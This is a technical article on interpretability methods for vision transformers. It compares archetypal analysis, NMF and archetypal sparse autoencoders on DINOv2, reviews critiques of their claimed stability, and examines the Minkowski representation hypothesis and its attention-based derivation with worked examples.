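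1. The leaf lies outside this triangle. Its nearest point there is $(1,1)$, so its code is $(0,0,1)$ and the squared error is 10. The other three crops have no error.
2. The leaf and the mixture now both have full weight on the third archetype, so its best position is their average, $(0.5, 2.5)$. The other archetypes stay where they are, and the error falls to 5.
3. The mixture now lies inside the triangle, with weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Only the leaf still has an error, of 2.5.
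4. A second update moves the third archetype to about $(0.07, 3.79)$. After recoding, the error is about 0.05.

The third archetype approaches the leaf, $(0,4)$. In the limit, the faint mixture is one half sky, one quarter wheel and one quarter leaf. A new activation at $(3,3)$ would lie outside the triangle. The nearest point in the triangle is $(2,2)$, so the activation's code would be half wheel and half leaf, with a squared error of 2.

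### What a cone ignores and what a hull ignores

Rescaling a point in a cone by a positive factor keeps it in the cone, but zero must be meaningful because the weights measure distance from the tip. A convex hull doesn't depend on where zero is, but it limits how large a reconstruction can be. For example, a cone needed only two atoms to fit the activations in the NMF example, $(2,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(1,1)$. Archetypal analysis needs three archetypes to fit them exactly, because $(1,1)$ is a scaled-down copy of $(1.5,1.5)$, the midpoint of the other two, and not a mixture of them.

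Normalising non-negative data turns the cone into a hull. Let $s(x)$ be the sum of the entries of $x$. If $x = \sum_j z_j d_j$ with non-negative weights, then

$$\frac{x}{s(x)} = \sum_j \left[\frac{z_j\, s(d_j)}{s(x)}\right] \frac{d_j}{s(d_j)} .$$

The weights in square brackets are non-negative and add up to 1, because $s(x) = \sum_j z_j s(d_j)$. Dividing every activation by its sum therefore moves it onto the slice of the cone where entries add up to 1, and this slice is the convex hull of the normalised atoms. Dividing by Euclidean length wouldn't produce a convex hull, since a mixture of two different vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1. Dividing by the sum fails for transformer tokens, whose entries can sum to zero.

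A bias, by contrast, is a problem only for the cone. Adding the same vector $b$ to every activation and every atom leaves mixing weights unchanged. Conic weights generally have to change, because the old ones would add $\big(\sum_j z_j\big) b$ to the reconstruction instead of $b$.

Doubling an image's contrast tests both properties. In this example, the only atoms are the wheel $(4,0)$ and the leaf $(0,4)$, and an image has the activation $(1,3)$. In a network without biases, doubling the contrast doubles the activation. The last two rows of the table add the offset $(1,1)$ to the activations and the atoms, as in a network with biases where the same neurons stay active.

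| Image | Activation | Conic weights (wheel, leaf) | Mixing weights (wheel, leaf) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 3) | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| Doubled contrast | (2, 6) | 0.50, 1.50 | 0, 1 |
| Original, with offset | (2, 4) | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| Doubled contrast, with offset | (3, 7) | 0.33, 1.33 | 0, 1 |

Without the offset, both conic weights double, which matches the change exactly. The doubled activation lies outside the hull, and the nearest mixture is pure leaf, so the wheel disappears from the code although it is still in the image. With the offset, the ratio of the conic weights changes from 1:3 to 1:4. The mixing weights are the same as without the offset, so they are just as wrong for the doubled image.

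Adding an archetype for a blank image helps up to a point. In the triangle above, doubling $(1,1)$ to $(2,2)$ transfers the weight of the sky to the wheel and the leaf, and the reconstruction stays exact. Doubling once more gives $(4,4)$, which is outside the triangle. Normalising each activation first would give all these images the same code, at the cost of discarding their contrast. (Alcacer and colleagues include a lemma that archetypal analysis is invariant to scaling, but it concerns rescaling the whole dataset, not one image.)

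This favours the cone for ReLU networks, where changes in contrast move activations along rays or at least along straight lines. Transformers have no obvious zero point, and their LayerNorm discards a token's length before the next layer processes the token, so a hull's limit on magnitude may matter less there.

### Outliers and missing extremes

Archetypes lie on the boundary of the data, so one strange activation can become an archetype. Cutler and Breiman warned of this, as *Consistency of archetypal analysis* (2020) notes. Suppose a corrupted crop adds the activation $(0,40)$ to the four above. The triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(4,0)$ and $(0,40)$ contains all five points, so it has zero error. The leaf, previously an archetype, is now represented as 90 per cent sky and 10 per cent corrupted crop. Any triangle that left out the corrupted crop would have a very large error. Robust versions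 of the method use a loss that grows more slowly for distant points, such as the Huber loss.

The true extremes may also lie outside the hull of the observed data, while archetypes must lie on its boundary, as *Probabilistic Archetypal Analysis* (2013) notes. For example, the six crops that each mix two of three concepts in the ratio 3 to 1 have a hexagonal hull that excludes the three pure concepts. Archetypal analysis therefore can't recover those concepts, and it needs six archetypes, all of them mixtures, to fit the crops exactly. NMF could in principle identify the pure concepts, provided that the atoms also met its conditions.

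One published relaxation lets each row of $W$ sum to any value between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$, for a small $\delta$. Archetypes can then leave the hull, but only by moving towards or away from the origin, so the result again depends on where the origin is.

### Dictionaries that depend on the random seed

Archetypal SAEs address a different problem, which is that two training runs of the same autoencoder can produce different concepts. In *Archetypal SAE*, presented at the ICML conference in 2025, Fel and colleagues measure this by scaling all atoms to length 1, matching each atom of one run to a different atom of the other, and averaging the cosines of the matched pairs:

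$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\; \frac1c \sum_{j=1}^{c} d_j \cdot d'_{\pi(j)} .$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one. The formal definition also lets atoms flip sign. Suppose one run produces the atoms $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and another produces $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The best matching pairs the two copies of $(0,1)$, with cosine 1, and the remaining two atoms, with cosine 0.6, so the stability is 0.8.

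For a TopK SAE trained on DINOv2, changing only the random seed gave a stability (the average cosine between matched atoms) of about 0.5. Fel and colleagues interpret this, as a first approximation, as half of the concepts recurring and half being new, but the average would also be 0.5 if every atom had turned by 60 degrees. In one of their examples, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had a cosine of only 0.58 with its counterpart in the other run. This match is poor but much better than chance, since the best match among 4,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.13.

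### The archetypal SAE

The proposed remedy is to keep the SAE's encoder and replace its free dictionary with $D = WA$, where each row of $W$ is non-negative and adds up to 1. Each atom is then a convex mixture of real activations, as in archetypal analysis. The codes need only be non-negative and sparse. They don't add up to 1, so

$$d_j \in \operatorname{conv}(A), \qquad zD \in \operatorname{cone}(A) .$$

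If an image's contrast doubles and its activation doubles with it, an archetypal SAE can double the code, which archetypal analysis cannot do. The SAE has the same geometry as convex NMF, but it uses a trained encoder and limits the number of active atoms. Alcacer and colleagues point out that this design does not push the atoms outward, so they need not be extreme in the sense of Cutler and Breiman. Sparsity can even favour atoms inside the hull. For example, an atom at $(1,1)$ lets the SAE represent the faint mixture of wheel and leaf with one active atom instead of two.

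For the DINOv2 model, $W$ would have one column for each of hundreds of millions of tokens. Fel and colleagues therefore run k-means on the activations and replace the data with the cluster centres, which form the rows of a matrix $C$. Training keeps $C$ fixed and adjusts only $W$. After each step, the code sets negative entries of $W$ to zero and rescales its rows. K-means worked better than four alternatives, including methods that detect outliers and one that computes a convex hull in ten dimensions.

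If $C$ contained all the corners of the data's hull, the substitution would lose nothing. But cluster centres are averages, so their hull is smaller than the data's. The relaxed version, RA-SAE, adds a slack term:

$$D = WC + \Lambda .$$

The slack lets each atom lie at most $\delta$ outside the centres' hull. The formula in the paper limits the size of $\Lambda$ as a whole, but the accompanying code limits the size of each row. At the start of training, $W$ is the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ is zero, so every atom is at a cluster centre.

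The hull constraint is less restrictive if one first subtracts the average activation, as Fel and colleagues say they did. If the data vary in every direction, zero then lies strictly inside their hull, so $\operatorname{cone}(A)$ is the whole space and an atom can in principle point in any direction. The same holds for the cluster centres, because their average, weighted by cluster size, is also zero. In practice, the starting point and the training procedure may still keep atoms near the centres.

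Fel and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the distance between two archetypal dictionaries, which is $2\sqrt{c}\,\|A\|_F$ for two runs on identical data. Any two dictionaries inside the hull satisfy this bound, however different they are, so the evidence for stability comes from the experiments.

### The benchmark

The main comparison covers five established methods, four vision models (ConvNeXt, DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard ViT) and five levels of sparsity. Three of the methods are SAEs. The other two are semi-NMF and convex NMF, used instead of plain NMF because plain NMF requires non-negative activations. The table gives detailed results for DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms, 90 per cent of them inactive at a time, and adds RA-SAE to the five methods. Distance from data is 1 minus the average cosine between an atom and the nearest real activation.

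| Method | Variance recovered, % | Stability | Distance from data | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with a penalty on the weights | 83.9 | 0.710 | 0.451 | 86.8 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5 | 0.542 | 0.551 | 141.6 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9 | 0.539 | 0.551 | 128.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4 | 0.925 | 0.430 | 5.4 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5 | 0.933 | 0.087 | 6.7 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3 | 0.927 | 0.060 | 5.9 |

RA-SAE is as stable as the NMF variants, which reconstruct poorly, and reconstructs as well as the ordinary SAEs, which are unstable. Its atoms are also the closest to real activations, as expected, since they start as averages of similar tokens.

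The stable rank, which Fel and colleagues treat as a sign of useful structure, complicates the result. It is the dictionary's total squared length divided by the squared length along its dominant direction. A value of 5.9 means about 17 per cent of the squared length lies along that direction, compared with 0.7 per cent for the TopK SAE. If most atoms share a component with the same sign, even wrongly matched atoms look similar, and the stability score rises. The three most stable methods are also the three with a stable rank below 7.

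A "plausibility" test asks whether the dictionary contains the directions that a classifier reads. For each class, it finds the atom with the highest cosine to the class's weight vector in the final layer, and then averages over classes. The scores for 32,000 atoms were as follows:

| Network | TopK SAE | Archetypal SAE, no slack | RA-SAE, $\delta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
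| ResNet-50 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ViT | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

With 512 atoms on ConvNeXt, RA-SAE with this much slack scored below the TopK SAE (0.12 against 0.17). On ResNet-50, RA-SAE without slack already scored 0.59 with 512 atoms, so a high score doesn't require a separate atom for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Scoring the k-means centres themselves would help interpret these results. Activations from one class cluster together at the end of a classifier, so the centres may already resemble the class directions.

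For the second test, Fel and colleagues made twelve sets of collages whose contents were known. Each collage showed four objects from a collection of 9 to 20, such as gems or playing cards. They trained every method on pooled activations with one atom per object, then found the atom and threshold that best predicted whether each object was in the picture. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 0.77 for k-means, 0.76 for convex NMF, 0.83 for semi-NMF, 0.81 for the TopK SAE and 0.95 for the archetypal SAE without slack. The archetypal scores on the other three networks were about 0.96.

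The lower scores are worse than they look, because an atom that never responds would already be 80 per cent accurate for an object from a collection of 20 and 56 per cent accurate for one from a collection of 9. Those are the shares of collages that don't contain the object. Of the evidence that doesn't depend on comparing two runs, the archetypal SAE's lead supports the method most clearly.

### The DINOv2 dictionary

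The DINOv2 dictionary in *Into the Rabbit Hull* comes from an archetypal SAE. It has 32,000 atoms, of which an average of eight are active per token. To train the SAE, Fel and colleagues applied k-means to the tokens of 1.4 million ImageNet images, including altered copies, and kept 128,000 centres. Each atom is a convex combination of those centres. The encoder has a single layer followed by BatchTopK, which keeps the largest codes across a batch of tokens. After 50 passes through the data, the SAE recovered more than 88 per cent of the variance.

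The mixing matrix has about 4.1 billion entries, while the dictionary it produces has 25 million. If the original tokens were used instead of centres, the matrix would have more than 10 trillion entries.

Eight active atoms out of 32,000 is a much stricter limit than the benchmark's 200 out of 2,000, so the stability of 0.927 may not carry over. The starting point may also differ, since the abstract of *Into the Rabbit Hull* describes a random initialisation of the dictionary, while the published archetypal code starts from the cluster centres.

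### Where the stability comes from

The most direct criticism concerns this starting point. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that k-means returns the same centres when run on the same data with the same seed. Every archetypal run therefore begins with the same dictionary, while ordinary SAEs begin with different random ones. Two archetypal runs have a stability of 1 before training starts, and their agreement after training may just be left over from this shared initialisation.

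They reran the published example, which uses DINOv2 patches from pictures of rabbits, and repeated it on a middle layer of the language model Pythia-160m. The distances below are 1 minus the stability, so lower is better.

| Method | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: $R^2$ | Pythia: distance | Pythia: $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal SAE, starting from the centres | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
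| TopK SAE, starting from the centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The archetypal SAE was more stable than a TopK SAE with a random start, but an ordinary TopK SAE that started from the centres was even more stable and reconstructed better. In these experiments, the shared start was enough to produce the stability, and the hull constraint reduced it.

Brzozowski and Chung also initialised the archetypal SAE randomly on Pythia and measured the average distance from each atom in one run to its nearest counterpart in another during training. For the archetypal SAE, this distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 after 50 million tokens, whereas for the TopK SAE it reached 0.17. This suggests that the constraint slows convergence, though the random initialisation may be partly responsible. Because the activations were centred, a random mixture of many centres would lie close to zero, which is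 a poor starting point for an atom.

They also object to the cosine, because if all activations share a large average component, all the centres point in similar directions and any two dictionaries built from them look alike. Centring reduced the average cosine between two DINOv2 centres from 0.298 to about zero. Brzozowski and Chung found no centring or standardisation in the published notebook or software library, although the paper says the activations were standardised. If the reported figures come from the same code, part of the stability of 0.927 may reflect the shared component, which would fit with the low stable rank.

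The evidence covers only one image class and one language-model layer, with no search over settings, and Brzozowski and Chung say longer training might change the order. They do not dispute that the atoms stay close to real data, and they leave open whether the constraint has other benefits. Starting from cluster centres also produces repeatable concepts with little computation. But repeatability that comes from a shared starting point is not evidence that the data determine those concepts. A stronger test would draw a new sample of images for each run, compute new centres from it, and compare the resulting dictionaries.

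### Codes that add up to one

A few related methods constrain the codes as archetypal analysis does but don't require atoms to be mixtures of data. In $p$ dimensions, these methods need at most $p+1$ archetypes to represent a point in the hull, so with many more archetypes the same point usually has many exact codes. The usual sparsity penalty, the sum of the weights, is always 1, so it can't be used to choose between them.

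Tasissa, Tankala and colleagues solved this in k-Deep Simplex (2023) by penalising distance. Their method learns a set of landmarks and represents each point as a convex mixture of nearby ones, with a penalty such as

$$\sum_j z_j \|x - d_j\|^2 .$$

Suppose the landmarks are at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line and the point is at 1.5. Weights of one half on 1 and 2 give a penalty of 0.25, while weights of one half on 0 and 3 give 2.25, so the penalty favours the nearer pair. *Locality Regularized Reconstruction* (2024) proves that this kind of penalty produces sparse codes under mild conditions. The method can be unrolled into an autoencoder in which each optimisation step is one layer.

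*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) introduced SpaDE, which gets a similar code from an SAE encoder. The encoder measures the activation's distance from each of a set of learned points, negates these distances, and finds the vector of non-negative weights summing to 1 that is nearest to the result. This last step, called sparsemax, gives distant points a weight of exactly zero. For example, the negated distances $-0.2$, $-0.5$ and $-2$ become the weights 0.65, 0.35 and 0.

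Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE because an encoder limits which concepts an SAE can find. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, an atom is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate. TopK can separate concepts by angle, but it uses the same number of atoms for simple and complicated concepts. SpaDE can also distinguish concepts that lie in the same direction at different distances from zero, and the team report that it finds concepts the other three miss. But a change of contrast alone can change which of SpaDE's atoms are active.

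These codes are less suitable when an activation combines several independent properties. Bhalla and colleagues argue that landmarks then have to cover every combination of the properties instead of each property separately. Ten colours and ten textures, for example, would take 100 landmarks instead of 20. The hull of the 100 landmarks can equal the Minkowski sum of a colour hull and a texture hull, just as the parallelogram was the hull of its four corners. But a code over the landmarks gives "brown and fluffy" a single weight, without separate values for how brown and how fluffy the patch is.

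## The Minkowski representation hypothesis and the argument from attention

The Minkowski representation hypothesis (MRH) gives each property its own small hull and adds one point from each, so it does not need a landmark for every combination of properties. Fel and colleagues proposed it in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, first posted on 8 October 2025 and published at ICLR in 2026. In the published text, they call it a working hypothesis and not a proved theory. In the abstract on the conference's website, they omit this qualification and present the hypothesis as the answer to the paradox that DINOv2's activations don't look as the linear representation hypothesis (LRH) would lead one to expect.

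### Atoms that crowd together

Under the LRH, a network should spread its concept directions out as evenly as it can to limit interference. Fel and colleagues, in a post about the work, compare this to the spacing of pores on a pollen grain or of repelling electric charges on a sphere. The ideal arrangement is a Grassmannian frame, a set of unit vectors whose largest overlap is as small as possible. The team's arrangement of 32,000 vectors, with overlaps of at most 0.066, approximates such a frame. Among the same number of random vectors, a typical pair would overlap by about 0.04 and the most similar pair by about 0.2.

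The DINOv2 dictionary differs from both arrangements. Most of its atoms are nearly perpendicular to each other, but some form tight groups that point in similar directions, and the overlaps reach more extreme values than those among random vectors. Its singular values also fall quickly, so a few directions account for much of the atoms' total squared length.

The atoms are grouped partly by the tasks they are useful for. Fel and colleagues trained linear readouts for several tasks and checked which atoms each readout relied on. For segmentation, which divides an image into labelled regions, the 50 most important atoms all respond along the outlines of objects. For depth estimation, the atoms fall into three families, one responding to perspective lines, one to shadows, and one to changes between fine and coarse texture. The 100 most important atoms for a task resemble one another more than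 randomly chosen atoms do, and span fewer dimensions.

Some of this crowding may come from the archetypal SAE rather than from DINOv2. In the earlier benchmark on the same model, its relaxed version had a far lower stable rank than an ordinary TopK SAE, so the method tends to produce a dictionary with a few dominant directions. Fel and colleagues note that the fast decay fits the uneven spread of the activations. Any method that minimises squared error will place more atoms where the data vary most. Random vectors and Grassmannian frames are useful reference points, but comparison with a TopK dictionary of the same size would show how much the hull constraint adds to the crowding.

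Fel has not abandoned the older picture. *A Beautiful Puzzle* (Lang, 2026), a condensed interview covering two years of work, quotes him as saying that features in a vision model are quasi-orthogonal and that their geometry seems to resemble a Grassmannian frame. The interview does not mention the MRH.

### Position, and what remains without it

The LRH also requires sparse codes. Most atoms in the dictionary are sparsely active, and those active more often tend to have smaller weights. But three atoms are weakly active across the whole dataset, and all three track a token's position in the image. Fel and colleagues conclude that the representation is partly dense, with a few features that are nearly always present alongside many selective ones.

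Running PCA on the 256 patch tokens of a single image and showing the first three components as red, green and blue produces a picture of the objects in the image, with gradual changes of colour inside them. A few components account for most of the variation among the tokens. Position was also the obvious explanation for this pattern. For five photographs of snow leopards, a shared set of components gave corresponding parts of the animals similar colours, so the pattern is not specific to one image.

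Neighbouring patches have similar positions, so smooth colours could simply reflect where each patch lies. To test this, the team trained linear decoders to predict a token's position at every layer. The decoders recovered precise positions up to layer 8 of 12, after which their accuracy collapsed. By the last layers, the directions that encode position had shrunk to about two dimensions. In real images, these directions matched the third to fifth principal components rather than the first two. Removing them from the tokens hardly changed the colour maps.

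Position therefore does not explain the maps. Fel and colleagues suggest that tokens instead interpolate between a few landmarks. The LRH doesn't predict this, but it doesn't exclude it either. If ten atoms are enough to represent all the objects in an image, its tokens all lie in a ten-dimensional subspace, and neighbouring tokens can contain the same atoms in gradually changing amounts.

### Convex concepts and prototypes

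The landmark idea has a precedent in the theory of conceptual spaces, developed by the philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. In this theory, an object is a point in a space of qualities such as hue, size or weight. A concept is a convex region of that space, so if two shades both count as red, every shade between them does too.

Convexity alone doesn't favour the MRH over the LRH. A linear classifier that labels an activation "red" whenever $x \cdot w$ exceeds a threshold also defines a convex region, which is everything on one side of a plane. The MRH adds that the regions are bounded and have corners, which act as landmarks. These corners, the archetypes, are extreme examples, whereas Gärdenfors builds his regions around typical ones, such as the most typical red, which lies well inside the region of reds.

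DINOv2's training gives a more direct reason to think of landmarks. During training, two extra modules (called heads, but unrelated to attention heads) compare the model's tokens with learned prototypes, 128,000 for each module. A softmax turns the comparisons into non-negative weights that add up to one. One module does this for the whole image and the other for hidden patches. Another term in the training objective keeps the representations spread out. Fel and colleagues describe each token's weights as a mixture of prototypes, and propose that tokens are mixtures of a few archetypal points from several such systems.

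This step is suggestive but not a derivation. The modules compute the weights from a token, but training doesn't require the token to equal the weighted average of the prototypes. An ordinary classifier also ends in a softmax over its classes, but its probabilities for "cat" and "dog" don't make the activation a mixture of a cat vector and a dog vector.

### The definition

Let $X$ be the set of a layer's activations, with $p$ numbers each, and let $D$ be a dictionary of $c$ archetypes, with $c$ much larger than $p$. Divide the archetypes into $m$ groups $T_1, \dots, T_m$, called tiles, with no archetype in two tiles. Each tile spans a polytope

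$$P_i = \operatorname{conv}\{d_j : j \in T_i\}.$$

In the published version, the MRH holds if three conditions are met:

1. The activations form the Minkowski sum of the polytopes, $X = P_1 \oplus \dots \oplus P_m$.
2. Every activation has a block-convex code. There is a small set $S$ of active tiles, with $|S| \ll m$, such that
$$x = \sum_{i \in S}\,\sum_{j \in T_i} z_j d_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j \in T_i} z_j = 1 \ \text{ for each } i \in S .$$
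3. The matrix $Z^\top Z$, which records how strongly each pair of archetypes occurs together, has blocks that match the tiles.

Fel and colleagues give the example of a token on a rabbit that combines an animal, a position and a depth. With invented weights and archetypes, its code might look like this:

| Tile | Archetypes | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | rabbit, cat, fox | 0.8, 0.2, 0 |
| Position | left, centre, right | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
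| Depth | foreground, background | 0.9, 0.1 |

The weights in each row add up to 1, so the whole code adds up to 3, the number of active tiles. Increasing the weight on "rabbit" reduces the weight on "cat" or "fox" but has no effect on the weights for position or depth.

With a single tile, the definition reduces to archetypal analysis. If every tile has just two archetypes, zero and some multiple of an atom, each tile contributes its atom at any strength between zero and a maximum. This is the sparse, non-negative code of an SAE with a ceiling on each weight. Because real activations are bounded, the MRH can describe almost anything that a sparse cone can, despite this ceiling. The MRH is therefore a distinctive claim only if tiles contain several archetypes that compete with one another.

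The definition in the preprint omits the third condition, and the accompanying text treats block structure as a natural consequence of the tiles, but the first two conditions do not generally imply it. Suppose two tiles are always active and have two archetypes each, with weights $u$ and $1-u$ in one and $w$ and $1-w$ in the other, where $u$ and $w$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The average product of two weights is $1/6$ within a tile and $1/4$ across tiles. Archetypes from the same tile therefore occur together less strongly than archetypes from different tiles, because the weights within a tile sum to 1 and one must fall as the other rises. If each tile is active only a fraction $\rho$ of the time, independently of the other, the two averages become $\rho/6$ and $\rho^2/4$, and the blocks appear once $\rho$ falls below two thirds. Tiles that describe something every patch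 has, such as position, would not produce clear blocks.

The SAE's codes showed no clear blocks. The eigenvalues of their co-activation matrix declined smoothly, and Fel and colleagues saw little evidence of separate modules. These codes come from a different model of the activations, so they don't refute the third condition, but they give no reason to introduce it.

### Few active tiles and the place of zero

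The first two conditions are generally compatible only if zero belongs to the polytope of every tile that can be left out. A Minkowski sum takes one point from every polytope, but the second condition leaves most tiles out, which is the same as adding zero for each of them. (In special cases, the other tiles could compensate for a polytope that lacks zero.) The animal tile, for instance, would need an archetype for "no animal" at zero, or a set of animals whose mixtures include zero.

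Even then, equality in the first condition is too strong. The segments $[0,a]$ and $[0,b]$ both contain zero, but their sum includes $a + b$, which needs both tiles. With 100 segments in independent directions, the sum includes a point that needs all 100. If every activation uses only a few tiles, the activations can't fill the Minkowski sum. A more consistent condition would place them in a union of smaller sums inside it, one for each choice of active tiles.

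Allowing any tile to be inactive also makes the decomposition depend on where the origin is, unlike a convex hull. If every tile in a Minkowski sum is active, a single tile can absorb a constant offset. But if any tile may be inactive, no tile is guaranteed to include that offset, so moving the origin changes which codes are possible. This is a drawback for transformer tokens, which have no obvious zero point.

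### From attention to a sum of hulls

The theoretical argument for the MRH starts from how attention works. The DINOv2 model studied here has 12 heads per layer. From each token, a head computes three vectors of $768/12 = 64$ numbers, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token with query $q$, the head compares $q$ with the key $k_i$ of every token in the image. The resulting scores, or logits, are $s_i = q \cdot k_i / 8$, and a softmax turns them into weights:

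$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}} .$$

Softmax exponentiates the attention scores and divides by their total, so the weights $\alpha_i$ are positive and sum to one. The head's output $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$ therefore lies in the convex hull of the value vectors $v_i$. Fel and colleagues state this as their first lemma.

Their second lemma covers what happens next. The head's output passes through a matrix $W$, and possibly an offset $b$ is added. Since the weights add up to one,

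$$\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i v_i\Big)W + b = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(v_i W + b).$$

The mixture keeps its weights, and only the corners of the hull move. Finally, the layer adds the projected outputs of its heads. With $h$ as an index for the head, the total is

$$y = \sum_{h=1}^{12} \sum_i \alpha_{h,i}\, v_{h,i} W_h \;\in\; \operatorname{conv}(V_1 W_1) \oplus \dots \oplus \operatorname{conv}(V_{12} W_{12}),$$

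where the rows of $V_h$ are the value vectors of head $h$. A sum of points from several hulls is by definition a point of their Minkowski sum.

An example with two heads and three tokens fits in the plane. Suppose the value vectors, after projection, are these:

| Token | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 0) | (2, 2) |
| 3 | (0, 3) | (2, 2) |

The hull for head 1 is a triangle. Two of head 2's values coincide, so its hull is a segment. Suppose head 1 computes the logits 1.10, 0.69 and 0 for one token. Their exponentials are 3, 2 and 1, so the weights are $1/2$, $1/3$ and $1/6$ and the output is $(1, 0.5)$. If head 2 has the weights $1/4$, $1/4$ and $1/2$, its output is $(1.5, 1.5)$. The attention layer adds the sum of the two outputs, $(2.5, 2)$, to the token.

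The Minkowski sum of the triangle and the segment is a pentagon with corners $(0,0)$, $(3,0)$, $(5,2)$, $(2,5)$ and $(0,3)$. The sum of the two heads' outputs stays in this pentagon whatever the attention weights are. It can't be $(4,4)$, for example, because the entries of $(4,4)$ add up to 8, while those of head 1's output add up to at most 3 and those of head 2's to at most 4.

This containment is exact and holds for every image and every layer of standard softmax attention. The difficulties arise in deriving the MRH from it.

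### A new polytope for every image

The value vectors come from the tokens, so they change with the image. Suppose that in a second image, head 1's value for the first token is $(2,2)$ instead of $(0,0)$, and nothing else changes. If head 1 puts nearly all its weight on the first token and head 2 on the second, the result is close to $(4,4)$, which was impossible with the first image. The proof treats the value vectors as a fixed set, so it gives a separate Minkowski sum for each image, whereas the MRH requires one set of archetypes for all of a layer's activations.

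The corners also have the wrong meaning. In the hypothesis, the archetypes of a tile might be "rabbit", "cat" and "fox". The corners in the attention argument are the projected values of 261 particular tokens, such as the patch in the third row and fifth column of one photograph. With 12 heads, each image has $12 \times 261 = 3{,}132$ such values.

A single set of hulls can cover all images if, for each head, we take the convex hull of the value vectors from every possible image. LayerNorm keeps the inputs to attention bounded, so these hulls are bounded too, and every attention output lies in the Minkowski sum of the twelve hulls. The same is true of any layer that adds twelve bounded vectors, with or without a softmax, because each vector lies in the convex hull of its possible values. The result is informative only if each hull has a manageable number of corners, which the attention mechanism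 does not guarantee.

If every value vector of a head were already a mixture of a few fixed archetypes, the head's outputs would be mixtures of the same archetypes in every image, because a mixture of mixtures is again a mixture. Attention can thus preserve an existing landmark structure, but the argument doesn't show how that structure arises.

The number of active tiles doesn't fit either. The MRH requires only a few of many tiles to be active, but if each head is a tile, then $m = 12$ and all twelve contribute to every token. A head could contribute almost nothing by placing its attention weight on a token whose value vector is almost zero, but the proof doesn't show that heads do this.

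### Whether a head can fill its hull

The lemmas show that outputs lie in the hull. The first condition of the MRH also requires the converse, that every point of the hull is a possible output. Fel and colleagues prove this under what they call mild reachability conditions. Roughly, these require that varying the query can produce any pattern of logits across the tokens, up to an added constant, which the softmax ignores.

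This condition fails for DINOv2. Each query has 261 logits, but a head computes them all from a query vector of only 64 numbers, so the possible patterns of logits span at most 64 dimensions. The constant that the softmax ignores adds one more, giving at most 65 of the required 261. The condition could hold for an image with 65 tokens or fewer, but not for the images in the study.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so its failure doesn't settle whether the hull is full. Consider a head with only one number per query and key, and three tokens with keys $-1$, $0$ and $1$. (Leave out the scaling of the logits.) A query $q$ gives the logits $-q$, $0$ and $q$, so the middle token has weight

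$$\frac{1}{e^{-q} + 1 + e^{q}} \le \frac13 .$$

If the three values are 0, 1 and 0, the hull is the interval from 0 to 1, but the output never exceeds $1/3$. If the values are $-1$, $0$ and $1$, like the keys, the output can reach every point in the hull except the endpoints $-1$ and $1$. The reachability condition fails in both cases. Whether a real head fills its hull depends on how its keys and values are related, which one would have to check for each head.

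The output can never reach a corner exactly, because a softmax weight can't be zero. The team proves that the corners are limits of possible outputs and shows how fast an output approaches one as a single logit's lead grows. If one token's logit exceeds each of the other 260 by 10, the output is within $260\,e^{-10} \approx 1.2$ per cent of the hull's diameter from that token's value. With a lead of 5, the same bound is 175 per cent, which doesn't restrict the output.

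A head that attends to only some of the tokens would also have a smaller reachable set, because its output lies in the hull of those tokens' values. If the selected tokens vary from query to query, the outputs fill a union of smaller polytopes, which need not be convex. Fel and colleagues prove this as well, and note that attention in vision transformers is often sparse in blocks. But the MRH needs sparsity between tiles, and this sparsity selects archetypes within a tile.

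The proof lets the query vary while the keys and values stay fixed, but in self-attention the queries come from the same 261 tokens as the values. Each head therefore produces only 261 outputs per image, and changing a token to obtain a new query also changes one of the corners.

### The rest of the transformer

The hypothesis is about a layer's activations, which are values of the residual stream rather than the output of a single attention layer. Adding the token's previous value to the attention output shifts the Minkowski sum by a different amount for each token. The union of the shifted sets can have almost any shape unless the previous values already have the structure to be proved.

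Feed-forward networks do not preserve mixtures. For example, a layer that maps a number $t$ to $(\max(0,t), \max(0,-t))$ sends $-1$ to $(0,1)$ and $1$ to $(1,0)$, but it sends their midpoint, $0$, to $(0,0)$ instead of $(0.5, 0.5)$. The segment from $-1$ to $1$ becomes a path with a corner at the origin. GELUs also bend segments, but more smoothly. The two lemmas therefore can't show that a whole transformer block preserves polytope structure.

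LayerNorm causes the same problem. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't an affine map, because its scale depends on the input, but add that many normalisation layers become affine after training, once the mean and variance are fixed. This is true of batch normalisation, but LayerNorm, which DINOv2 uses, still computes a new mean and variance for every token. Ignoring the learned scale and offset, it sends $(4,0)$ to $(1,-1)$ and $(0,2)$ to $(-1,1)$. An affine map would therefore send their midpoint $(2,1)$ to $(0,0)$, but LayerNorm sends it to $(1,-1)$, the same output as for $(4,0)$.

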